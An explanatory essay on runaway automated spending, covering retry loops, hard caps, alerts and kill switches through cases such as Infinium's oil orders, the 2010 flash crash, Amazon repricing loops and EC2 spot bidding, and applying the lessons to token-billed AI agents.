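# What runaway automated spending tells us about agents with budgets

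## How automated systems come to overspend, and the kinds of limit

An automated spending system is software that can commit its owner's money or paid resources without a person approving each step. Trading firms use such software to send orders to stock exchanges, and advertisers use it to bid for space on web pages. Cloud computing customers use it to rent extra machines over the internet whenever their programs need them. Programs that set prices also count, since they bind a seller to terms that nobody at the firm has looked at. The newest examples are AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, choosing actions and using tools until they finish a task or something stops them.

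Automated systems are useful because they spend money without a person approving each purchase, often faster than a person could follow. When one of them goes wrong, it usually keeps buying at its normal speed. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. Smaller failures lead to bills of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars that somebody discovers in the morning.

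In a runaway, the owner's own system keeps spending when the owner would stop it if they knew the facts. This differs from a shop choosing to pay for ten times its usual computing during a holiday sale, or a company being billed for machines that a thief rented with a stolen password. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing Cloud Cost Anomalies*, guidance from an industry body for people who manage cloud bills, similarly distinguishes expected spikes, security breaches and misconfigured services. It also suggests comparing cost with business done to tell a busy day from a fault. During a sale, the cost of serving each order stays level while the total climbs, whereas a program repeating a failed job runs up costs with no orders to match.

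A trading program that makes the bets its owner wanted, then loses money when prices move, is not a case of runaway spending. Cases where an owner set a generous budget and later regretted it are harder to classify. The best evidence is often what the owner did on first seeing the running total.

### Loops and stop rules

Nearly every runaway involves a loop, in which a program repeats a step. A stop rule should end the loop when a condition is met, such as an order being filled, a file arriving, or a total reaching a set figure. Sometimes the programmer never wrote a stop rule. Sometimes the rule depends on a broken counter, so the program keeps ordering shares it already holds. A rule can also work as written but not limit spending. "Try again until the upload succeeds" is a sensible instruction for moving files, but it doesn't limit the cost if the upload can never succeed.

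A retry loop is a failed step that repeats in this way when each attempt costs money. Khan (2026) points out in *Token Budgets* that retries at a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars when nothing limits the total. Anyone reviewing one of those payments would approve it, and a limit on the size of a single purchase would allow them all. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs firms that trade by algorithm, therefore requires limits on repetition as well as on order size. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is in effect a second stop rule outside the program, and it works even if nobody has found the fault inside.

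Software can overspend in all of these ways without aiming to spend more, so a runaway bill is weak evidence that capable systems tend to seek resources.

### Rate and delay

The cost of a runaway follows from simple arithmetic:

overspend = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a faulty program spends $200 a minute, all of it unwanted. An alert goes out after 10 minutes. The person on duty reads it 30 minutes later, then takes 5 minutes to decide what to do and shut the program down. By then the fault has lasted 45 minutes and cost $9,000. If the same program had a $500 limit, checked before each purchase, spending would stop after two and a half minutes without anyone having to intervene.

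The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a rule from the American stock-market regulator, shows how quickly a faulty algorithm can run up orders. Fast algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, a faulty one that ran unnoticed for two minutes, with orders averaging 300 shares at $20 a share, would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The loss would be a different figure, because a trading firm can resell the shares it bought, perhaps at a worse price. A customer who has rented a thousand idle computers overnight has nothing to resell.

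Slow overspending can add up to as much as a sudden spike. The FinOps Foundation gives the example of an extra $500 a day, which a large company may ignore as trivial but which comes to $15,000 after 30 days. The Foundation also warns that a problem can take up to 36 hours to show up in billing data. At $200 a minute, a 36-hour delay would cost $432,000 before anyone could read an alert.

Engineers who keep websites running use a similar sum for outages. Google Cloud counts the time a service is unreliable as time to detect plus time to repair. For spending, the sum should include a separate term for the decision between those two steps, because somebody has to judge whether the spending is a fault, and the person who reads the alert may have no authority to shut down a service that customers are using.

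### AI agents and tokens

The formula assumes a steady rate, which AI agents often don't have. Companies that sell access to language models generally charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of a word. In an ordinary chat, the model answers a person's questions, but an agent works in rounds. In each round, the model reads its instructions and the record so far, writes a reply and calls a tool, such as a command that opens a file. The result is added to the record, and the next round begins.

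Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, studied this process by running eight language models, most of them from 2025, on 500 software-repair problems, four times each. The full history went back to the model in every round, so the owner paid for the early text again and again. Suppose that each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 rounds the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 2.55 million in all. After 100 rounds the figure is 10.1 million. Twice the rounds cost about four times as much, before any discount for repeated text. (Such discounts existed in the experiment, and the text going in still dominated the cost.)

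Overall, the agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chats about code or single reasoning problems. Token use could differ by a factor of 30 between two runs at the same task, although a given model's most expensive run of four typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. The models also tended to spend more on problems they all failed than on those they all solved. Bai and colleagues think it likely that the models had no reliable way to detect a hopeless task and stop. If so, the weak point is the stop rule, because an agent's loop normally ends when the model itself marks the work as finished.

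Agents can also delegate part of a task and its budget to other agents. Ten agents working at once can spend ten times as fast as one, and each may delegate again.

### What each control can do

A hard limit, or cap, automatically blocks further spending once the total reaches a set figure. An alert is a message that spending has passed a threshold, and it does not stop the spending by itself. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a guide for customers who pay to use its models from their own programs, states that requests continue as before after an alert but return an error after a hard limit is reached. In terms of the formula, an alert can shorten the time to notice, but the rest depends on whoever receives it. Even a fast alert is of little use if no one is there to see it. The European Commission requires trading firms to generate alerts within five seconds of the event, but it also requires the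 trader in charge and independent risk staff to monitor trading in real time.

The case against hard limits is that they also stop spending the owner wants. OpenAI warns that they can interrupt a working service. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) answers that most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. He would make caps the default and let owners remove them by ticking a clearly worded box. His view of what most people prefer is a plausible guess, but a shop on its busiest day of the year might well prefer a large bill to an interruption in service.

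Hard limits are also less exact than the name implies. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that relies on estimated costs, lets requests already in progress finish, and does not stop charges for rented machines and storage. It advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. If someone manually lifts the cap after it takes effect, it will not take effect again that month unless the owner also raises the amount.

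How much a system can overspend depends a lot on whether it checks its limit before or after each purchase. A check beforehand can refuse a purchase that would exceed the limit, while a check afterwards counts only costs already recorded, so it can only prevent the next purchase. With a $500 limit and purchases of $40, a system that checks beforehand stops after twelve purchases, at $480, while one that checks afterwards makes a thirteenth and stops at $520. The overspend is small when purchases happen one at a time, but if ten programs each start a $40 purchase when the total is $480, the total will be $880 by the time the system checks it.

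The SEC told brokers to count orders when they enter the market. It rejected one firm's request to count only completed trades, but it let brokers discount open orders by a realistic estimate of how many would be filled. The SEC also said that a broker that allows a customer $1,000,000 across five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but may not raise one limit because another is unused. AI agents that share a delegated budget can likewise spend the same remaining money unless each has its own fixed share, or all of them draw on one counter that processes purchases one at a time.

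A check before spending requires an estimate of what the next step will cost. A share order has a stated size, but nobody knows in advance exactly how long a language model's reply will be. The simplest estimate that Khan tested set aside four to six times the actual cost, and a limit based on such an estimate can block work that the budget would have covered. But as long as the estimates are not too low, the check caps the owner's loss even if the agent never halts.

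OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*, a guide to managing these settings by script, describes a rate limit as a constraint on use over time. The limit may apply per minute or per day. Cutting the faulty program above from $200 to $20 a minute would reduce its 45-minute cost to $900, but the total would keep growing for as long as the program ran.

A kill switch immediately cuts a system off from the market or service, and a person or a program can trigger it. ESMA (2017), the European Union's markets regulator, considers one essential where an algorithm is not behaving as expected. Under the European Commission regulation, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately and identify the algorithm and trader behind each order. Without that record, an operator who cannot find the faulty algorithm has to cancel everything, a much harder decision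 to make quickly. The switch does not reverse completed trades, so the firm keeps any shares it has already bought. If a person has to trigger the switch, the system also keeps running while they notice the problem and decide whether to act.

Exchanges can also impose a trading halt, which is a pause in trading when prices move too far or too fast. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, part of the British financial regulator's handbook, lists mechanisms to manage volatility, limits on how many orders each member may send per second, and powers to suspend a member or cancel its orders. A halt gives everyone time to think, including people at firms that have done nothing wrong. But only price movements trigger it, so it will never stop a program that steadily buys things it does not need at ordinary prices.

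An audit is a review, inside or outside the firm, of whether the controls exist and would work. The SEC rule requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year and their chief executives to certify the result. An audit can find a missing limit before a runaway starts, but it can't stop one in progress. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists firms' failure to establish reasonable order limits and preset credit thresholds among the findings on its *Market Access Rule* page. An audit limited to documents can pass a control that would fail in use, which is a reason to test the controls as well. The European Commission requires a yearly test of the arrangements for dealing with disruptions, including those for shutting an algorithm down.

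### Comparing one case with another

To learn from a runaway, we need to know what the loop was, which control existed at the time, whether that control acted, and who or what ended the spending. In the invented case, the control was an alert that worked as designed, and a person ended the spending at $9,000. Real cases are often less clear because spending can stop for reasons unrelated to any control, such as the account running out of money or a stranger noticing an absurd price and writing to the seller. The final bill is then a poor guide to what the same fault could cost next time.

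## The first trading failures, the 2010 flash crash and trading halts

In 2003 an employee of an American trading firm switched on an algorithm that was not part of their job, and the firm was insolvent 16 seconds later. It took the firm 47 minutes to realise this and call the clearing bank that settled its trades, which was also unaware. Carol Clark reports the incident in *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Her source is a remark that the chief executive of Eurex, a European derivatives exchange, made at an industry conference in 2007. Clark does not name the firm, so the figures rest on one person's account.

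If these figures are roughly right, the firm took about 176 times as long to notice the loss as the algorithm took to cause it. The later European rule requiring alerts within five seconds would hardly have helped, because someone would have had only 11 seconds to read the alert, understand it and stop the algorithm. A limit would have had to act automatically to save the firm.

Some firms traded without such limits because the limits slowed them down. A broker's systems normally checked a customer's orders against preset limits on price and quantity before sending them to the exchange. With unfiltered or "naked" access, the customer skipped those checks by sending orders straight to the exchange. The Chicago Fed also describes MF Global, a futures broker that lost $141.5 million in February 2008 when a rogue trader placed orders outside business hours. The broker had removed its trading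 limits to make trading faster, though this was not a runaway, since a person chose to make the trades.

In a closer example from 2007, a Credit Suisse trader who was also a programmer changed the settings of an algorithm, which then went into a loop and sent the New York Stock Exchange 600,000 messages in 20 minutes. The exchange rejected about 400,000 of them, but the messages still badly slowed its traffic.

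### Infinium's three limits

Infinium Capital Management, a Chicago trading firm, had automatic limits when it started using a new algorithm on 3 February 2010. The algorithm was supposed to trade an energy fund against crude oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at an agreed price on a later date. Instead, it sent 6,767 orders in about three seconds, each to buy one oil contract, according to the *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against the firm by CME Group, which owns the exchange where this happened. Within 24 seconds of the first order, Infinium had bought 4,612 contracts of 1,000 barrels each, or about $355 million worth of oil.

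One of Infinium's limits would shut the algorithm down if it placed too large an order, but every order was for a single contract. Another capped the number of contracts the algorithm could buy or sell, but it was still set to values meant for the fund, and somebody had configured the algorithm the wrong way round, so that it traded oil against the fund. The programmer was relying on another safeguard, which should have stopped trading once Infinium completed ten or more trades in a second. It had worked many times before, but this time it didn't stop trading, even though the firm averaged about 190 trades a second. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against the programmer records this failure but doesn't explain it.

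Infinium's own procedure required a trial in a simulated market and six to eight weeks of testing on past data, but the programmer had finished the final version the night before and tested it for an hour or two. CME Group fined the firm $350,000 and the programmer $50,000. Both settled without admitting or denying that they had broken the rules.

A Reuters report, repeated in Finextra's *HFT firm's faulty algo blamed for oil price surge*, put Infinium's loss at about $1 million, or roughly 0.3% of the value of the oil it bought. The loss was small because Infinium could resell the oil. Reuters also linked the fault to a $1 jump in the oil price, although the prices Infinium paid varied by only 78 cents.

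It was the firm's second such failure in just over three months. On 28 October 2009 another Infinium system tried to sell 136 futures contracts on the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology, companies. It then repeatedly raised the order's size and lowered its price, and sent dozens more orders, many of which it changed in the same way. In seven seconds it sold 6,958 contracts. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011), the system had malfunctioned similarly three weeks earlier. To stop it from trading, Infinium had only told its traders, verbally, to disable the function until the firm could rebuild the software. The fine for the October failure was $500,000.

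### 6 May 2010

The flash crash involved a much larger order, and the algorithm that carried it out had no known fault. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company chose to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its investments against a fall in share prices. E-minis are futures that rise and fall with the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Reuters later identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to Fortune (2015).

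The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report on the crash that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's description of the seller's instructions. The algorithm was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". It was set to stop at 75,000 contracts, and it did, but it had no minimum price or maximum speed. The official report compared this sale, which took about 20 minutes, with an earlier one of similar size by the same company. The earlier sale used people as well as algorithms, took account of price and time, and lasted more than five hours.

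Sellers commonly tie their sales to volume to avoid swamping a market, reasoning that a busy market can absorb more. But the algorithm's own sales add to the volume. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts but did not want to hold them for long, so they resold them, often to one another, and every resale counted as new volume. In one 14-second stretch, according to the official report, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200.

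A simplified model shows how this feeds back into the rate of selling. Suppose that 10,000 contracts a minute would change hands anyway, and that each contract the algorithm sells is traded eight times within the minute, counting the first sale. Then:

next minute's volume = 10,000 + (0.09 × 8 × this minute's volume)

The algorithm starts by selling 900 contracts, which produce 7,200 trades and bring volume to 17,200. It therefore sells 1,548 the next minute, and volume rises to about 22,400. Volume eventually levels off near 35,700, with the algorithm selling about 3,200 contracts a minute, more than three times its starting rate. If each contract changed hands more than about 11 times, volume would never level off, and the algorithm would keep selling faster until it ran out of contracts.

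Meanwhile, offers to buy were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, gives figures from the full list of waiting orders. Offers to buy covered about 100,000 contracts in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 at 2:40 p.m. New York time. Over the next four minutes or so, they fell to about 1,000. Trading volume rose throughout, so the algorithm treated a market short of buyers as a busy one. The E-mini's price fell by 5% in about five minutes.

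At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange does this when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price more than six index points. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price drops to a given level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through, and the market then reopens with an auction. According to Duffy (2010), testimony to the Senate by the exchange's chairman, the E-mini reopened at 1056.75 and climbed to 1097 within three minutes.

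The algorithm kept selling as the price recovered. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, at an average of about 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, at about 7,000 a minute. The speed of selling alone therefore probably doesn't explain the fall, because the price rose once buyers returned, even though the algorithm was selling nearly three times as fast.

The pause covered only the futures market, and the worst falls in the stock market came afterwards. According to Berman, trading firms told investigators that their systems were reaching internal limits on losses and holdings, and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Many stopped trading, which was sensible for each firm but left hardly any buyers. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in America, was down 23% and then, a minute later, 36%. Some sell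 orders met only "stub quotes", which are placeholder offers to buy at a penny or so that nobody expects to honour. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The United States already had a trading halt for the whole stock market, introduced after the crash of 1987, but the flash crash did not trigger it. The halt required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10%, and the index fell a little over 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered the halt so late in the afternoon.

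### The dispute over causes

CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, objected to the official account the day after its release. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The seller also completed more than half of the order while prices were rising. The exchange had an interest in how the crash was explained, but its figures are compatible with the regulators' figures.

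Berman replied that such arguments did not address the investigators' claim, which was that the order changed how other traders behaved over several minutes. The investigators had known from the start that the individual sales did not line up with the price moves. On this view, a seller with 5% of the volume could still have a large effect if the traders who normally buy were already holding as much as they would accept.

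The trading records support that last part. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account on 6 May and the three days before, and classed 16 very active ones as high-frequency traders. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts during that period, and slower traders with a similar business never held more than 1,500. An order for 75,000 was far more than both groups together could absorb. The high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell, so it is hard to argue that they panicked, though they did sell about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price was dropping further. The official report drew partly on an early version of this research, whose lead author worked at the CFTC, so the two are not independent.

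Kirilenko and colleagues mention another explanation, from Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Normally, when the E-mini becomes cheaper than the fund, traders buy the E-mini and sell the fund, which brings buyers from the stock market into the futures market.

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, for spoofing. A spoofer places orders without intending to complete them, to make others believe that many people want to buy or sell. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's false orders helped create the conditions for the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and the CFTC (2016) reported that he had also admitted its allegations in a proposed settlement. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.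 The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), which reported the sentence, says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

The guilty plea settles whether Sarao broke the law, but it is much weaker evidence about what moved the market, since a defendant making a deal has little reason to dispute the economics. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, calls the claim that he caused the crash unsupported. The case also reflects poorly on the first reviews. Two weeks after the crash, Duffy told senators that the exchange's staff had examined the most significant traders and found no evidence of improper activity.

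The algorithm seems to have put heavy pressure on a market already short of buyers, and Sarao's orders may have made the shortage somewhat worse. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without one or the other to check. But no one disputes that the algorithm lacked limits on price and speed, and a price floor would have stopped it from selling at the lowest prices, whatever caused them.

### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

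The SEC proposed a ban on naked access in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, that November. The rule applies to any broker with direct access to a stock exchange, whether the broker is trading for itself or for customers. The broker's systems must block any order that would exceed the customer's preset credit limit or the broker's preset capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier orders. These checks happen before any money is spent, and the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, so a customer cannot switch them off to save time. Staff who watch for problems must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

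The checks address some of the early failures better than others. The firm in the 2003 story seems to have lacked a credit limit. A test for duplicates might have caught Infinium's thousands of identical orders, which passed its limit on order size. But a credit limit or a test for mistakes would probably not have stopped the order of 6 May, which was deliberate, arrived in small pieces and came from a company with a $75 billion portfolio. The rule covers shares and other securities, so it would not have applied to oil futures or the E-mini in any case.

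The rule also lets brokers choose the figures, while they compete for customers who want speed. The Chicago Fed (2012) reported that some brokers advertised how fast they could check an order, and might be tempted to loosen their checks to go faster. Firms can also fail to comply with the rule, as the SEC found Knight Capital did in August 2012.

### Price bands and single-stock halts

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC also approved a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The trial began with the companies in the S&P 500 and soon covered about 1,000 companies and some funds. By October 2010 the pauses had affected about a dozen shares.

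These pauses began only after a trade had taken place at a bad price, and one mistaken trade could stop the market in a healthy company. From 2013 exchanges replaced them with price bands, a system called limit up-limit down. For most large companies the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $100, no trade can take place below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer from sellers falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Such a band would prevent a fall like Procter & Gamble's, whose shares went from 23% down to 36% down in a minute.

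Berman supported the idea but warned that it treats "only the symptom". It is a poor defence against a runaway in particular. Infinium's oil purchases stayed within a price range of about 1%, and its Nasdaq sales within a range of less than 2%. Neither episode would have triggered a halt even if the same bands had applied to those markets.

### August 2015 and March 2020

The bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when American markets opened after a steep fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The price of a fund usually stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had not yet opened or had stopped trading, so traders could not tell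 what a fund was worth or offset the risk of buying it. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, and many halted more than once.

Each halt followed the rules, but the halts were meant to bring buyers back and they kept some buyers away. Berman had described a version of this problem in 2010, when traders' separate pauses began and ended at different times. Exchanges later changed the restart process so that more trading would resume through a single auction with enough orders on both sides.

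In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the halts covered the whole market. Under rules revised after the flash crash, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes. This happened on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On the first three days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on 16 March it closed 12% down. These further falls don't mean the halts failed, because investors had real news to worry about and a halt is meant to give them time to think, whatever they then decide. The penny trades of 2010 did not happen again.

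### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Halts could also make a fall worse. If investors expect trading to stop at 7% down, those who need to sell may hurry to do so at 5% or 6% to avoid being locked in, and their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), which showed that this rush to trade before a halt can also make prices more volatile.

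On 4 January 2016, China introduced a system that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it hit the second within minutes of reopening after the first halt. The authorities suspended the system that night. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the market closed for the day. But prices were also falling for other reasons, so it is unclear how much of the selling the limits caused.

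More careful measurements are less alarming. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), by David Cho and colleagues, studied minute-by-minute trading in Taiwan, where a share could not rise or fall by more than 7% in a day. Prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one was weak. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied the American halts of March 2020 and reported a year later that it had found no significant magnet effect. However, its members were judging a system that they ran or used, and they had little evidence, because three of the four halts came within minutes of the market opening.

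## Price and bidding programs that push each other up, from 2011

In the flash crash, an algorithm's own sales helped raise the trading volume that determined how fast it sold. Two booksellers on Amazon created a simpler loop in the spring of 2011, when each used a program that based its price on the other's. They ended up asking more than $23 million for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook from 1992.

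In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recounts how a researcher in his laboratory went to buy another copy of the book. It was out of print, but Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Both new copies came from sellers with thousands of customer ratings. When Eisen looked again the next day, each new copy cost nearly $2.8 million.

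By watching the page, he worked out the rules. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. One full round therefore gives:

bordeebook's next price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × its current price ≈ 1.268 × its current price

At 27% a round, the price doubles every 2.9 rounds (log 2 ÷ log 1.268). On the second day Eisen saw bordeebook's copy reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds would bring it to within $50 of $23,698,655.93, the peak he recorded on 18 April.

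Each pricing rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a few cents. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book, hoped buyers would pay extra for its better ratings, and needed a margin of about 27% because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order. A seller who tested either program against a rival with a fixed price would have seen nothing wrong.

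Prices in such a loop rise without end if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall if it is below 1. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, the product is 0.9801, and the price halves roughly every 34 rounds. Prices can also settle if a rule includes a fixed amount. Suppose one seller charges 90% of the other's price, and the other charges 90% of the first's plus $5. Wherever their prices start, they settle at about $23.68 and $26.32.

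Neither bookseller's program checked whether its price was reasonable. A price cap in either one would have stopped both, because each based its price on the other's. If profnath's program had stopped at $500, bordeebook's could not have gone above $635.29.

The loop ended when someone at profnath noticed the price and lowered it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing. On 19 April profnath's copy cost $106.23 and bordeebook's cost $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath had also gone back to its old rule, the price would have passed its previous peak after another 51 rounds.

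Nobody had to pay $23.7 million for the book. A listing is only an offer, and a seller who sets an absurdly high price loses only sales. By coincidence, the cryptocurrency exchange DeversiFi mistakenly paid the same amount in 2021 as a fee for a single transaction. It got the money back only because the recipient chose to return it, according to The Block's *Ethereum user pays $430,000 in transaction fees for a failed payment* (2021).

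### Goods for a penny

Absurdly low prices are more dangerous to a seller than absurdly high ones, because buyers accept them. On Friday 12 December 2014, from 7pm to 8pm, a fault cut the price of some goods on Amazon's British site to as little as 1p. The affected sellers all used RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Its website called the service "risk free and safe in every way", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014).

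ChannelX (2014) reported that some sellers made many hundreds of sales in that hour, partly to people who bought things they didn't need. The owner of a video games shop told Channel 4 News that his company had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. Another seller, quoted by Expert Reviews, put the loss at about £20,000 overnight.

Brendan Doherty, who ran RepricerExpress, said the company had fixed the fault within an hour and then spent several more hours restoring the old prices. This was quick for a Friday evening, but it only prevented new sales. Amazon said it couldn't cancel orders it had already dispatched and charged for, according to Fortune (2014). The seller who lost £20,000 complained that Amazon was still sending out goods after being asked to stop. Amazon agreed not to penalise the sellers.

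Doherty said at the time that the company was still looking for the cause, and there is no sign that sellers' programs had been undercutting one another. Whatever the cause, a minimum price would have blocked the sales if the seller or Amazon had enforced it separately from the repricing program. A minimum set inside that program might have failed with the rest of it.

### Amazon's auctions for spare computers

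Bidders can push up a price that they have to pay. In late 2009 Amazon began to auction time on its spare computers. Each customer named the most they would pay per hour, and Amazon published a "spot price" that moved up and down. Customers who bid more than the spot price got machines and paid the spot price rather than their own bid. If the spot price rose above a customer's bid, Amazon shut down that customer's machines.

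A very high bid seemed to protect against interruption at no extra cost. Boutelle (2009), in *Gaming the Amazon Spot Market*, recommended the tactic in the auction's first week. A reader replied in 2011 that it worked only if other customers didn't do the same.

This happened because of how Amazon set the price. Chelupati and Pary later wrote in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that the spot price was the highest bid Amazon could not fill. Suppose Amazon has 100 spare machines, and customers have placed 60 bids of $1,000 an hour and 80 bids of 50 cents an hour. The highest unfilled bid is 50 cents, so every winning bidder pays 50 cents. If Amazon then needs 50 of the machines for other customers, the highest unfilled bid becomes $1,000, and each of the 50 remaining winners pays $1,000 an hour.

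Something very similar happened in September 2011, when the price of one type of machine on Amazon's spot cloud market, where machines normally cost less than a dollar an hour, reached $999.99 an hour. Miller (2011) reports in *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market* that, according to Amazon, demand suddenly used up the spare capacity, and one customer had placed a number of bids at $999.99 to avoid interruption. If Amazon was following its usual rule, some of that customer's own unfilled bids set the price for the machines it already had. Ten machines would have cost the customer about $10,000 an hour.

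Such spikes were rare. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2013), Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues studied 64 price histories, mostly from 2010, and concluded that customers' bids determined the price only about 2% of the time. The rest of the time, Amazon seems to have set the price using a hidden minimum that moved randomly within a narrow band. This minimum did not limit how high bids could push the price.

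Amazon introduced a cap on bids on 20 December 2013, more than two years after the $999.99 price. By default, customers could bid no more than four times the ordinary hourly rate, so the highest bid for a machine that normally rented for 90 cents an hour was $3.60. Amazon told customers in an email, reprinted in Simpson (2013), *Amazon Web Services Puts Cap On Spot Instance Pricing*, that the cap would protect them from unexpected charges. Simpson suspected another motive, to stop thousands of companies from using high bids to get permanent machines at a discount. Both explanations could be true, since the same high bids caused both problems.

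The cap made mistakes much cheaper but left the incentive to bid high. By 2015 the maximum bid was ten times the ordinary rate. Sharma, Irwin and Shenoy found in *How Not to Bid the Cloud* that customers could still bid the maximum without penalty. An attentive customer could move to an ordinary machine as soon as the price rose. The head of a company that resold Amazon's services described the bidding to DCD, a trade magazine, as a "game of chicken".

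In November 2017 Amazon stopped using bids to calculate prices. Since then it has set prices that change slowly, over days or weeks, and customers can only set a maximum they will pay. This ended the spikes caused by bidding, but DCD, citing research by Wolski, Krintz and colleagues (2018) in *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, reports that average prices were between 37% and 61% higher afterwards. The change also broke a tool that Wolski's team had built to predict how long a given bid would keep a machine running.

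### Bidding contests between trading bots

On Ethereum, a public network for cryptocurrency, bots have bid against one another many times a second. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, which at the time appeared about every 15 seconds. Miners, who assembled the blocks, usually put the transactions that offered the highest fees first. The fee is the amount of computing a transaction uses, measured in "gas", multiplied by a price per unit that the sender chooses. A sender can replace a waiting transaction with an otherwise identical one that offers a higher price.

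Trading bots search Ethereum's exchanges for mismatched prices, such as one person offering to sell a token for less than another will pay. Only the first bot to trade gets the profit, so the bots try to outbid each other for first place in the next block. For *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded these contests over nine months from six computers around the world.

On 15 November 2018, one contest began when someone offered to buy a token at ten times its market rate, probably because of a typing error. The prize was about 0.79 ether, then worth $267. Two bots opened with bids of about 25 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). Within 14 seconds, one had placed 42 bids and the other 43, and the highest bid was 8,856 gwei.

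The winner was lucky, because the bid that counted was one it had made after five seconds, at 134 gwei, and it paid only $5.13. The bots kept bidding for almost nine more seconds, presumably because the result had not reached them. If the block had come at the end of the bidding instead, the top bid would have cost about 1.00 ether, more than the prize.

Bidding more than a prize is worth can make sense under these rules because the loser pays too. A losing transaction usually still goes into the block, where it fails but incurs a fee. In this contest, the losing transaction used about 30% as much gas as the winning one. At a bid of 8,856 gwei, losing would have cost about 0.30 ether, while winning would have meant a net loss of only 0.21. Each bot could therefore limit its loss by raising its bid, which increased what the other stood to lose.

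Most opportunities didn't end this way. In a typical case the winning bot kept about 65% of the revenue, often because no other bot had competed for it. Many contested prizes brought almost no profit, but winners still kept most of the money on average. Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots had settled into a kind of unspoken cooperation. The bots were also doing what their owners built them to do, so few of the contests were strictly runaways.

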